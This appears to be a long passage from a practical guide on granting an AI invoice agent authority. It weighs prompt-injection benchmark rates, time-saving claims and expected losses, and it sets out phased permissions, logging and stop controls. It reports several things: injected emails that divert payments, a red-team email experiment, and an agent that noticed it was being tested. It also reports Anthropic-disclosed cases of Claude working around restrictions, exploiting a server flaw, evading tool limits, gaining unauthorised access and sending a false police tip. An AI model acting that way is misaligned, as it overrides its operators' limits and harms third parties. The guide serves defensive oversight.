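The formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Several tests report success rates for both single and repeated attempts, so this assumption can be checked. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which covers an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

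| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, first version of Shade | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% (27 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

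The formula's estimate is close for 10 or 15 attempts but much too high for 100 or more, probably because attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others. In the Shade test, all 200 attempts failed in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When success rates vary like this, putting the average rate into the formula always overstates the average chance of at least one success.

This affects what the 70% means for a company. If one company in ten has an agent that fails in 5% of attempts and the other nine have agents that never fail, the average rate is still 0.5%. After 240 attempts, the vulnerable company has almost certainly lost money and the others have lost nothing, so 10% of the companies are victims. None of them faced a 70% risk, and a company could learn which group it was in only by testing its own agent.

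Attackers also learn, which raises the risk. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. A thief who receives $4,200 knows that the attack works and can send it again the next day, with much better odds than 0.5%. The expected 1.2 successes a year could then be far too low, even if the 70% is too high. Across the whole competition, where people could change their methods and share what they knew, Gray Swan saw successes arrive at a roughly constant rate.

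### Why a benchmark rate is not a forecast

The results for Claude Opus 5 show how much the measured hijacking rate depends on the test. All except the FrontierBreach result come from Anthropic's system card.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attack success rate | With Anthropic's extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, against Shade | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.4% | Not reported |
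| Using a browser | 2.09% | 0% |
| Coding, first version of Shade | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| FrontierBreach office tasks | 10.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, second version of Shade | 90.93% | 18.21% |

The same model's highest rate is about 500 times its lowest. None of these tests used the invoice agent's own tools, instructions or incoming mail. Injected text alone can't redirect a payment to a new account if the payment software refuses every account that staff haven't confirmed. That holds whatever the model's benchmark score, and a good score won't fix a gap in the software.

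Companies can't easily compare one lab's published figures with another's. VentureBeat compared the labs' safety documents for models released by spring 2026 and found that Anthropic tested four kinds of agent for Claude Opus 4.8 and reported results for repeated attempts. OpenAI tested only GPT-5.5's connectors, against known attacks, and gave a single score. Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

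An average can also hide the result that matters most. CAISI's 57% is an average across five harmful tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious program. The attack that ran the program had a high success rate and could have given an attacker control of the computer. The invoice agent's report should give separate rates for diverted payments, leaked prices and ignored invoices, because the money lost in a successful attack differs greatly among them.

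A forecast also needs the number of attempts, which no benchmark can supply. The 240 a year is an assumption, and a real company might get anywhere from two to two thousand poisoned invoices. The incoming mail filter can give a rough minimum, because it counts the attempts it recognises. The company can combine that count with the success rate from its own tests to estimate the yearly risk for a range of values. It should repeat the tests, with some new attacks each time, whenever the model, a tool or the instructions change.

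## Check the promised time savings stage by stage

A company gives an agent authority because it expects the agent to save work. It needs a separate estimate of the saving for each grant of authority, because letting an invoice agent read a bill carries much less risk than letting it pay one. Vendors advertise a percentage or a number of minutes saved, often for a different job, and rarely publish a figure for each grant.

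A buyer can test a speed claim after getting answers to four questions:

- Which task did the product speed up, and where did the task start and end?
- What is the comparison: the same staff before the purchase, a similar team without the product, or an industry average?
- Did someone measure the time, or did users estimate it?
- Does the figure subtract the time people spent checking and correcting the output?

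For example, "processes invoices 80% faster" could be restated as "between an invoice's arrival and its scheduled payment, clerks spend 12 minutes on it without the agent and 2.4 minutes with it, including checks and corrections." Anyone can test the restated claim by timing clerks as they process invoices with and without the agent.

### Vendor claims at their source

The widely repeated figure that workers save 40 to 60 minutes a day comes from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, and ChatGPT Enterprise users estimated that the product saved them this much time per "active day". OpenAI describes no comparison group and doesn't mention time spent checking the product's output.

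Accounting and finance staff reported the largest savings per message, but the survey covers people using ChatGPT for all kinds of work and provides little evidence about an agent that processes invoices by itself. A clerk who saved 40 to 60 minutes a day would save 14 to 21 hours over a month of 21 working days.

Anthropic has published a larger estimate. The company examined 100,000 conversations with Claude and concluded that the average task took 18 minutes instead of 90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Research commissioned by OpenAI and Anthropic claims that workers are more efficient*. Anthropic acknowledged that this leaves out time people spend on the task outside the conversation, where much of the checking would happen.

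Sellers of finance agents make claims closer to the invoice example. Coupa (2026), a seller of purchasing and payment software, announced in August that its agent for preparing payment batches had handled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks. It reported that one customer saved $2,000 of staff costs in a week, for about $27 in AI credits, but didn't say how the customer calculated this. At $40 an hour, $2,000 pays for 50 hours of work. The agent handled about 480 payments in an average week, so even if they all belonged to this customer, the saving would be more than six minutes per payment. That seems a lot for grouping invoices that someone has already approved, so a buyer should ask to see the calculation.

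The claim also covers only preparing payments. A person or a separate system still has to release the money, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. A company therefore can't use Coupa's $2,000 to justify an agent that sends payments.

AppZen, another seller, says in *AI agents for accounts payable* that its agents cut invoice cycle time by 91%. Cycle time is the number of days from when an invoice arrives to when it is ready for payment, and the invoice spends most of those days waiting. AppZen cites an industry average of 11.6 days for teams without agents and 1 day for its own most automated deployments. A fall from 11.6 days to 1 is 91%, so the claim seems to compare AppZen's best case with other companies' average. For the first year of use, AppZen gives a figure of 3 days, which would be a 74% cut.

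AppZen also shows a dashboard with 1,008 hours saved on 18,432 invoices, or 3.3 minutes per invoice. This figure is more useful to a buyer than the 91% because it measures staff time. At that rate, a company with 1,000 invoices a month would save 55 hours a month.

| Claim | Task | Comparison | How anyone knows | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 40 to 60 minutes a day | Any work with ChatGPT | The worker's idea of a day without it | Survey | Not mentioned |
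| Coupa: $2,000 in a week | Preparing payment batches | Not stated | One customer's figure | Not mentioned, and someone still approves the release |
| AppZen: 91% shorter cycle | Arrival to readiness for payment | Apparently an industry average | AppZen's own figures | Part of the elapsed days, but not counted in staff minutes |

### What workers tell other researchers

Surveys by organisations with nothing to sell give smaller average savings. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly US series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, employed people who used generative AI in the past week estimate how many extra hours they would have needed without it. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the savings came to 2.2% of all work hours by the second quarter of 2026, and 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the past week. If users work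 the same hours as everyone else, they saved an average of about 5.6% of their time, or 27 minutes a day in a five-day, 40-hour week.

In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of recent users said AI had saved them three hours or more that week. A quarter said they saved less than an hour, 10% saved nothing, and 3% needed more time. OpenAI's range would be 3 hours 20 minutes to 5 hours a week for someone who used ChatGPT every day. The two results are compatible, since many people use AI on only one or two days a week, but the Census Bureau's results make OpenAI's range a poor forecast for a whole workforce.

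Time savings also vary widely between workers, which an average doesn't show. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults, found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. An accounts department should ask a vendor for results from other accounts departments.

All of these figures are still people's own estimates. They come from sources with less stake in the results than OpenAI has, but workers may misjudge their time in the same direction whoever asks them.

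### METR's trials and the gap between felt and measured time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested how far such estimates can be wrong. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that they took 19% longer with AI than without it. The programmers believed that AI had made them faster, and overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points on average.

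The slowdown was measured among 16 people using tools from the first half of 2025, so the result is now out of date. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

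By February 2026, METR no longer trusted this experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made recruitment harder too. Some programmers also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

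METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, but that the researcher might never have thought worth building. Similarly, if an agent in an accounts department wrote weekly reports on supplier prices that no clerk had ever written, the hours "saved" wouldn't shorten anyone's day.

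Even the lower numbers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

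Some people won't work without AI, so the newest experiment gave everyone AI and varied the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares one model with another, but a buyer who saw only "1.8 times faster" might think it meant faster than working by hand.

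The programmers' work has little in common with paying bills, so none of these percentages belongs in a forecast for the invoice agent. But the programmers had just finished their tasks and were still wrong about whether AI had helped, so a company should time its clerks instead of asking them whether the agent saves time.

### Field evidence on agents in office work

Randomised experiments on agents doing office work are still rare. The best one published in 2026 is reported in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It took place in August 2024 at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and covered 647 customer service workers and about 681,000 chats. In one group, workers supervised an agent that handled standard problems, and the workers handled all other chats themselves. The rest worked without the agent.

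Chats that qualified for the agent became 16.8% shorter. But they made up only 5.8% of all chats, so they can account for roughly one percentage point of the 3.2% overall saving. Most of the remainder came from the other chats, which became 1.8% shorter, probably because the agent left workers with more attention for them.

Handing work back and forth took extra time. A person took over in 65% of the chats that the agent started.

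| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration compared with a similar chat handled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | 19% longer |
| A worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 65%, but a manager who planned staffing around it would have far too few people. Customers also rated the qualifying chats 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale, although they were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

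The agent in the experiment is more than two years old, so a current one would probably hand over fewer chats. The experiment also measured how long each chat lasted, and workers handled about three at once, so a shorter chat doesn't save an equal amount of staff time. Still, the invoice agent will have the same kind of handover. A clerk who gets an invoice that the agent couldn't match has to work out what the agent already tried, and may need more time than if the invoice had come straight to them.

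A Harvard Business School experiment could soon add better evidence. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) is a registered trial at a large company, with about 2,000 expected participants. It compares agents that staff build for their own work, a centrally built agent, and the standard Microsoft Copilot. The main outcome is the quality of the work, and time is a secondary outcome. The registration dates from February and lists no results.

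Time savings from older tools were hard to trace. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* describes a randomised study of 7,137 workers at 66 companies, in which active users of an AI assistant spent about two hours less per week on email. The researchers found no clear sign that the time went into other tasks. A Danish study that linked surveys with official records found no effect of chatbots on pay or recorded working hours after two years, and largely ruled out effects above 2%. If the invoice agent frees 100 hours a month, the company gains only if it has other work for the clerks or needs fewer hours from them.

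### Why one fast stage saves only its own share

The Taobao result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose one stage takes a fraction f of the total time, and a tool makes that stage s times as fast. The share of the total time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

However large s becomes, the saving can't exceed f. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

A clerk might take 12 minutes to handle an invoice by hand: 6 to read it and match it with the order, 2 to decide what to do, 3 to enter the payment and 1 to reply to the supplier. A tool that writes replies ten times as fast saves 0.9 minutes, or 7.5% of the total. One that reads and matches invoices ten times as fast saves 45%. Even if it did this instantly, the clerk would still have half the work to do.

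The formula assumes that the other stages take as long as before, but in practice they may take longer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares software teams at early and late adopters of AI, covering 718 companies. After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review. The number of finished tasks rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

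The companies weren't randomly assigned to adopt agents, so other differences between them could have affected the result. But the explanation fits *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a survey in which some engineers said that prompting and reviewing can take more time than the tool saves. The survey's figure for hours saved excludes the time people spend on AI-written material from colleagues, so a worker can report a saving while someone else does the extra checking. In an accounts department, this would happen if the agent rejected more invoices and purchasing staff had to answer more queries as a result.

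### The time ledger for the invoice agent

A time ledger lists the staff minutes that remain at each level of authority. The ledger below and the company it describes are invented. It uses the 12 minutes per invoice given above, so processing 1,000 invoices a month by hand takes 200 hours.

| What the agent may do | What clerks still do | Clerk hours a month | Hours saved | Extra hours saved by this step |
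|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything, at 12 minutes per invoice | 200 | 0 | – |
| Read and match | Check the result for 1 minute, then decide, enter and reply | 117 | 83 | 83 |
| Draft the decision, payment and reply | Approve every invoice, at 2 minutes each | 33 | 167 | 83 |
| Act alone if the invoice matches a purchase order and the bank details haven't changed (80%) | Approve the other 200, at 2 minutes each | 7 | 193 | 27 |
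| Act alone on everything | Nothing | 0 | 200 | 7 |

Each additional grant of authority saves less time than the one before. An agent that reads and drafts, but can't send money or mail until a clerk approves, saves 167 of the 200 hours a month. Letting it pay the 800 routine invoices without approval saves another 26 hours and 40 minutes. Letting it pay the remaining 200 saves only 6 hours and 40 minutes more, and fraud is most likely among these invoices because they have no matching order or have new bank details.

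If the last version of the agent saves 200 hours, but the company could save 193 of them without the last grant of authority, only the other seven count in favour of that grant. A vendor could present all 200 as the saving, and the company might then weigh the full total against the risk of fraud.

### How the answer changes with checking time

The two-minute figure for approval is the most likely to be wrong, because finding a missing order or asking purchasing about a price takes longer.

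| Minutes to approve an invoice | Saved if clerks approve all 1,000 | Saved if clerks approve 200 | Saved if clerks approve none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 167 hours | 193 hours | 200 hours |
| 5 | 117 hours | 183 hours | 200 hours |
| 10 | 33 hours | 167 hours | 200 hours |

If approval takes ten minutes per invoice, letting the agent act alone on routine invoices saves another 133 hours, more than any other step. So the claim that later grants of authority save less holds only when checking is quick. The final grant always saves a quarter as much as the one before it, because it removes the check on 200 invoices instead of 800.

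The ten-minute row also applies to a company that chooses to check the 200 doubtful invoices more closely. That company saves 167 hours, the same as if its clerks approved every draft in two minutes, and they are less likely to develop approval fatigue.

The ledger leaves out the 3 hours and 20 minutes a month that clerks spend confirming suppliers' new bank accounts. An agent that acted alone on everything would appear to save this time too, but only because nobody would phone the supplier. The ledger also omits security testing and sample reviews of routine payments. If the last grant of authority required one more day of security testing a month, the testing would take longer than the 6 hours and 40 minutes the grant saved.

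AppZen sets a target of processing 85% to 90% of invoices with no human involvement after a year, arguing that a person who has to handle every invoice remains the bottleneck. This is a fair point about elapsed time, since an invoice can wait three days for a two-minute approval, but the wait rarely costs money unless the supplier offers a discount for early payment.

Lighter supervision may bring returns sooner. In Salesforce's *New Study of 2,025 Agentic AI Leaders*, a May 2026 survey, companies with lighter oversight of their agents said they reached a positive return in 7.2 months, compared with 9.3 months for those with heavier oversight. But among companies with below-average governance, 32% discovered that an agent was exceeding its limits only after a serious error, compared with 18% of those with above-average governance. Salesforce sells agents, and the respondents all influence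 decisions to buy them, so the reported return times deserve little weight. The finding about errors is more credible because it doesn't help Salesforce sell anything.

### Replace the invented numbers with measured ones

The company can measure its own time savings at each stage with a trial of a few weeks. It should time the current process before the trial starts, because it can't reconstruct those figures once the agent is running. Software can record when a clerk opens and closes each invoice, which is more reliable than memory.

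The company then assigns invoices at random, half to clerks working by hand and half to clerks working with the agent's drafts. If clerks could choose, they might keep the easy invoices for the agent, much as METR's programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The company should count the time spent on every invoice, including those the agent fails to finish, and the time other departments spend answering the agent's questions. Some errors surface only when a supplier complains, so the company should keep adding correction time for a month or two after the trial.

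A hundred invoices in each group are enough for a first answer. If handling times have a standard deviation of six minutes, the trial will estimate the average difference to within about 1.7 minutes, with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to confirm or refute a saving of ten minutes per invoice, but not to show whether approval takes two minutes or three. If it takes two, letting the agent handle routine invoices without approval saves 27 hours a month; if it takes three, 40 hours. The company can measure this by timing the approvals directly, since every draft a clerk approves adds a measurement.

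## Decide how much authority to grant and when to withdraw it

The time ledger shows how many hours each grant of authority saves, and the stage map shows which paths it opens to an attacker. To compare the two, the company has to express both in money. For each grant, the value per month is

h × w − k × p × L

where h is the extra hours saved, w is the cost of an hour of staff time, k is the number of hostile attempts a month, p is the share that succeed, and L is the average loss from a success. The product k × p × L is the expected loss, meaning the average over many months. Unlike the chance of at least one success in a year, it doesn't require the attempts to be independent.

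### The calculation for the invoice agent

All the inputs here are invented. The company pays €40 for an hour of a clerk's time. It receives 20 hostile emails a month, and 0.5% of them succeed, so it can expect one successful attack every ten months.

The loss depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If it pays matching invoices through the narrow payment tool, an attacker can't choose the account or the amount, but might get it to pay a genuine bill that the company meant to dispute, at an average cost of, say, €500. If the agent can also change bank details, an attacker could use a false account number to divert every payment to that supplier until someone notices. Five weeks of payments at €10,000 a week would cost €50,000.

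| Added grant | Path it opens | Time saved per month | Added expected loss | Loss per success at which the grant stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and match | False information on a clerk's screen | €3,333 | Depends on the clerk | €33,333 |
| Draft the decision, payment and reply | A false draft for a clerk to approve | €3,333 | Depends on the clerk | €33,333 |
| Pay matching invoices alone | A payment the company meant to hold | €1,067 | €50 | €10,667 |
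| Change bank details and pay the rest alone | Payments to a thief | €267 | €5,000 | €2,667 |

Letting the agent pay matching invoices gains the company €1,017 a month. Letting it change bank details loses €4,733.

Full authority saves €8,000 of staff time a month and adds €5,050 of expected loss, so it seems to be worth €2,950. A company that looked only at these totals would miss that the last grant saves €267 and adds €5,000 of the expected loss. Without that grant, the agent would save €7,733 and add €50 of expected loss.

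The last grant breaks even when p = 267 / (20 × 50,000), or about one successful attack in 3,750. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 11,250 attacks without a success. Paying matching invoices breaks even at a success rate of 10.7%, so 28 attacks without a success would be enough to rule out a higher rate. Both tests should use many attack techniques.

### How far the inputs can move

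The table changes one input at a time and gives the monthly value of each grant.

| Change | Pay matching invoices alone | Change bank details and pay the rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | +€1,017 | −€4,733 |
| 2 hostile emails a month | +€1,062 | −€233 |
| 200 hostile emails a month | +€567 | −€49,733 |
| Success rate of 0.1% | +€1,057 | −€733 |
| Success rate of 10% | +€67 | −€99,733 |
| Approval takes ten minutes instead of two | +€5,283 | −€3,667 |
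| Loss per success a tenth as large | +€1,062 | −€233 |
| Loss per success ten times as large | +€567 | −€49,733 |

No single change makes the bank-details grant worthwhile, but two together can. For example, with 2 hostile emails a month and a success rate of 0.1%, the grant gains €167.

Paying matching invoices yields a net gain in every row, but only because the payment tool keeps the loss small. If the tool also accepted unconfirmed account numbers from the supplier portal, a matching invoice could send money to a thief, and at €50,000 per successful attack the grant would lose €3,933 a month. The portal attack doesn't need injected instructions, so its success rate could be far above 0.5%.

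### When an average is a poor guide

With the bank-details grant, the company would expect 1.2 successful attempts a year, costing €60,000, in return for €3,200 of saved time. The losses would vary from year to year. If the attempts were independent, about three years in ten would pass without a success, and roughly one in eight would bring at least three, costing €150,000 or more. A manager who tried the grant during a year without a success would see only the savings.

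Averages are even less useful for rarer and larger losses. Suppose one hostile email in 100,000 could cost the company €1 million. The expected loss is only €200 a month, less than the €267 that the last grant saves. But the company would lose €1 million in about one year in 400 and nothing in the others. If that loss would bankrupt it, the savings in the other years would not make up for it. The one-in-100,000 rate would also be close to a guess, because ruling out a higher rate would take about 300,000 attacks that all failed.

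For losses it couldn't survive, the company should set a ceiling and let the payment software enforce it. If the software pays each supplier at most €10,000 a week, the most a thief can divert is:

€10,000 × number of altered supplier records × weeks until someone notices

A weekly limit on record changes controls the second factor. The third depends on how well the company monitors the agent. Finding a false account number after one week instead of five cuts the loss from €50,000 to €10,000.

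### What six national cyber agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* takes a stricter view. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with five partners: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

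The guidance sorts the risks into five categories:

| Category | What can go wrong | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or an intruder uses its identity | It can still write to the bank-details table after losing the tool |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is weak from the start | The software checks permissions only when the agent starts |
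| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | Told to clear the queue, it pays invoices it should have held |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | A purchasing agent's false order makes a false invoice match |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Three logs each record part of a wrong payment, and none explains it |

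None of these requires an attacker. For behaviour, the guidance gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. For structural risk, it describes agents that keep replanning and handing vague tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some then invent results, which others accept as true.

The agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and to add access and independence in stages. Organisations should evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to extend or reduce its authority. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until security practices mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

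The guidance recommends that organisations limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It doesn't set a threshold for low risk or estimate how much loss its advice would prevent.

### The case for granting more

Taken literally, the advice rules out almost everything the invoice agent does. Suppliers' prices and account numbers are sensitive, so the agent couldn't even match invoices with orders. The company would give up €7,733 a month to avoid risks that other controls have already reduced. A task's name is also a poor guide to the possible damage. A tool that pays suppliers only the amount on the order, to an account that staff have confirmed, can do less harm than a careless email, even though "paying suppliers" sounds dangerous.

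The €5,000 of added loss assumes that a clerk would have stopped every attack, but people miss attacks too. The testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If clerks stopped the same share of frauds, removing their approval would add only €680 of expected loss a month.

Models have also become much harder to hijack. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting anyone to email an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to persuade it to reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked, even though the assistant's security instructions were only a few lines long.

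This is a good case for letting the agent pay matching invoices, because the break-even attack success rate is far higher than any rate consistent with 6,000 failures. It isn't strong enough to let the agent handle bank details. Even if clerks stop only 13.6% of frauds, they prevent €680 in losses, and their time costs €267. Their check pays for itself if it stops more than about one fraud in 19. It would cost slightly more than it saved if clerks refused only 5% of bad requests, as testers did after 50 or more prompts, so the company needs to keep the queue short and require a phone call to the supplier.

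The email experiment also leaves too much doubt. If 6,000 independent attempts had all failed, that would rule out success rates above about one in 2,000. At that rate, the bank-details grant would add €500 a month in losses and save €267. But the attempts weren't fully independent. For part of the experiment, the assistant read emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that this looked like a security exercise. Irarrázaval had also told the assistant not to reply to emails, although it could. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same agent and model with a wider set of goals, one email attack in 50 succeeded.

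The agencies' advice therefore seems too strict for matching invoices and right for bank details. But the calculation counts only the company's own losses. If an agent leaks suppliers' prices, the suppliers bear much of the loss. At a power company or a hospital, a hijacked agent could harm people who had no say in the decision. The agencies wrote partly for operators of critical infrastructure, who have more reason to follow the advice literally.

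The guidance also suggests that organisations consider simpler solutions, including dropping work of little value. Ordinary software can compare an invoice's fields with an order and call the payment tool. If it handles the 800 matching invoices, the company gets the €1,067 without giving an agent any authority to pay. The company should therefore compare the agent with that software as well as with a clerk.

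### Add authority in phases

If the company still chooses an agent, it could apply the agencies' phased approach like this. The thresholds are invented.

| Phase | What the agent may do | Move on when | Go back a phase when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on copies | Match last month's invoices, with no effect on real payments | Its results agree with the clerks' on 500 invoices, apart from differences someone can explain | – |
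| Drafts | Prepare payments for a clerk to approve | Timing shows a real saving, and varied test attacks stay below the break-even rate | Clerks start approving drafts without reading them |
| Small payments | Pay matching invoices under €1,000 from suppliers with a year's history | Three months pass without an unexplained payment, and staff can stop the agent within 15 minutes | Anyone finds a payment that the log can't explain |
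| All matching invoices | Pay within the limits for each supplier and each day | No further phase | A hijack succeeds, the model changes, or a rehearsal fails |

Changing bank details isn't in any phase, because the company would need 11,250 failed attacks to justify a saving of €267 a month.

The trial should look like real work, because the guidance warns that agents may behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Irarrázaval's assistant worked out that it was being tested. An agent that sees fifty invoices from "Test Supplier Ltd" may be more careful than it will be when it has 200 real invoices to process in December.

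One confirmed hijack is enough reason to return the agent to its previous, lower level of authority, even if its average results still look acceptable, because the attacker can repeat it. The company should remove the agent's permission to make payments rather than tell it to stop in the system prompt, because the model may not follow that instruction.

### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

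An agent can also do harm without being attacked. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways its developers hadn't intended. It submitted a sensitive form, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

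According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and had a form for tips. The page contained no description of a suspect, but the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and sent the tip.

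| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The notification date comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police hadn't noticed the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that when they searched their records, they found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

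The cause was the model's own behaviour, not an outside attacker. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. It thinks the false tip was different and that the model was probably just producing example content. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. For a company, the delay matters more than the harm in this case. If a false account number for a supplier went unnoticed for ten weeks, with payments of up to €10,000 a week, the company could lose €100,000.

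The invoice agent could also persist after a tool blocks it. When the payment tool returns "account not confirmed", the agent might retry with another order number or ask the supplier for a new invoice. The list of forbidden actions for Haiku 4.5 had a gap, and one for the invoice agent would probably have a gap too. A list of permitted actions, enforced by the tools, is safer because any action left off it is forbidden.

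The loss calculation covers only hostile emails, so it leaves these cases out. To include them, the company can add n × q × L, where n is the number of runs and q is the share in which the agent oversteps by itself. At 1,000 runs a month, an agent that overstepped once in 10,000 runs would cause 0.1 incidents a month, as many as the hostile emails do. Nobody has measured q for an invoice agent, so the sample reviews and the logs are the only way to estimate it.

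### What to log

The log should let an investigator reconstruct why the agent acted, without relying on the agent's explanation. For each run, the software should record:

- what started the run, and which email and invoice the agent was processing
- the exact versions of the model, system prompt and tool descriptions
- the text the agent read, with its source
- every tool call with its arguments and result, including calls the software refused
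- who approved an action, what their screen showed, and when they decided
- any change to the agent's permissions, and who made it

Refused calls deserve particular attention. A single refusal may be a harmless mismatch, but five attempts to pay one supplier in different ways suggest that the agent has been hijacked or is working around a restriction. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends checking agents' reports against system logs and looking for differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did. For payments, the company should compare the agent's log with the bank's statement every day.

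The guidance warns that agent logs can become very large and repetitive. The invoice agent's 5,000 tool calls a month are a minor storage problem, but nobody will read all the entries. A program should search them for specific outcomes, such as a changed account number, a payment near the limit or an email to an address that isn't on file.

A search for past incidents can miss some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases. This search left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case,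 from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning for signs such as web addresses and then having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other cases as serious.

The original search covered only the systems where the invoice company expected trouble. The company should search every system the agent can write to, including ones it believes the agent cannot write to. It should also keep the logs for at least a year, since an investigator in August may need a record from January. The logs will contain suppliers' prices and account numbers, so only a few people should be able to read them.

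### Who can stop the agent

After a summer of incidents with AI agents, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) argued that companies need to know how quickly they can stop an agent connected to their systems. An engineer TechTarget interviewed pointed out that one wrong decision can lead to others because the agent bases its next actions on the mistake.

Several people should be able to stop the invoice agent, each with a different power:

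| Who | What they can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Any clerk | Pause all the agent's payments | Anything looks wrong, without asking a manager |
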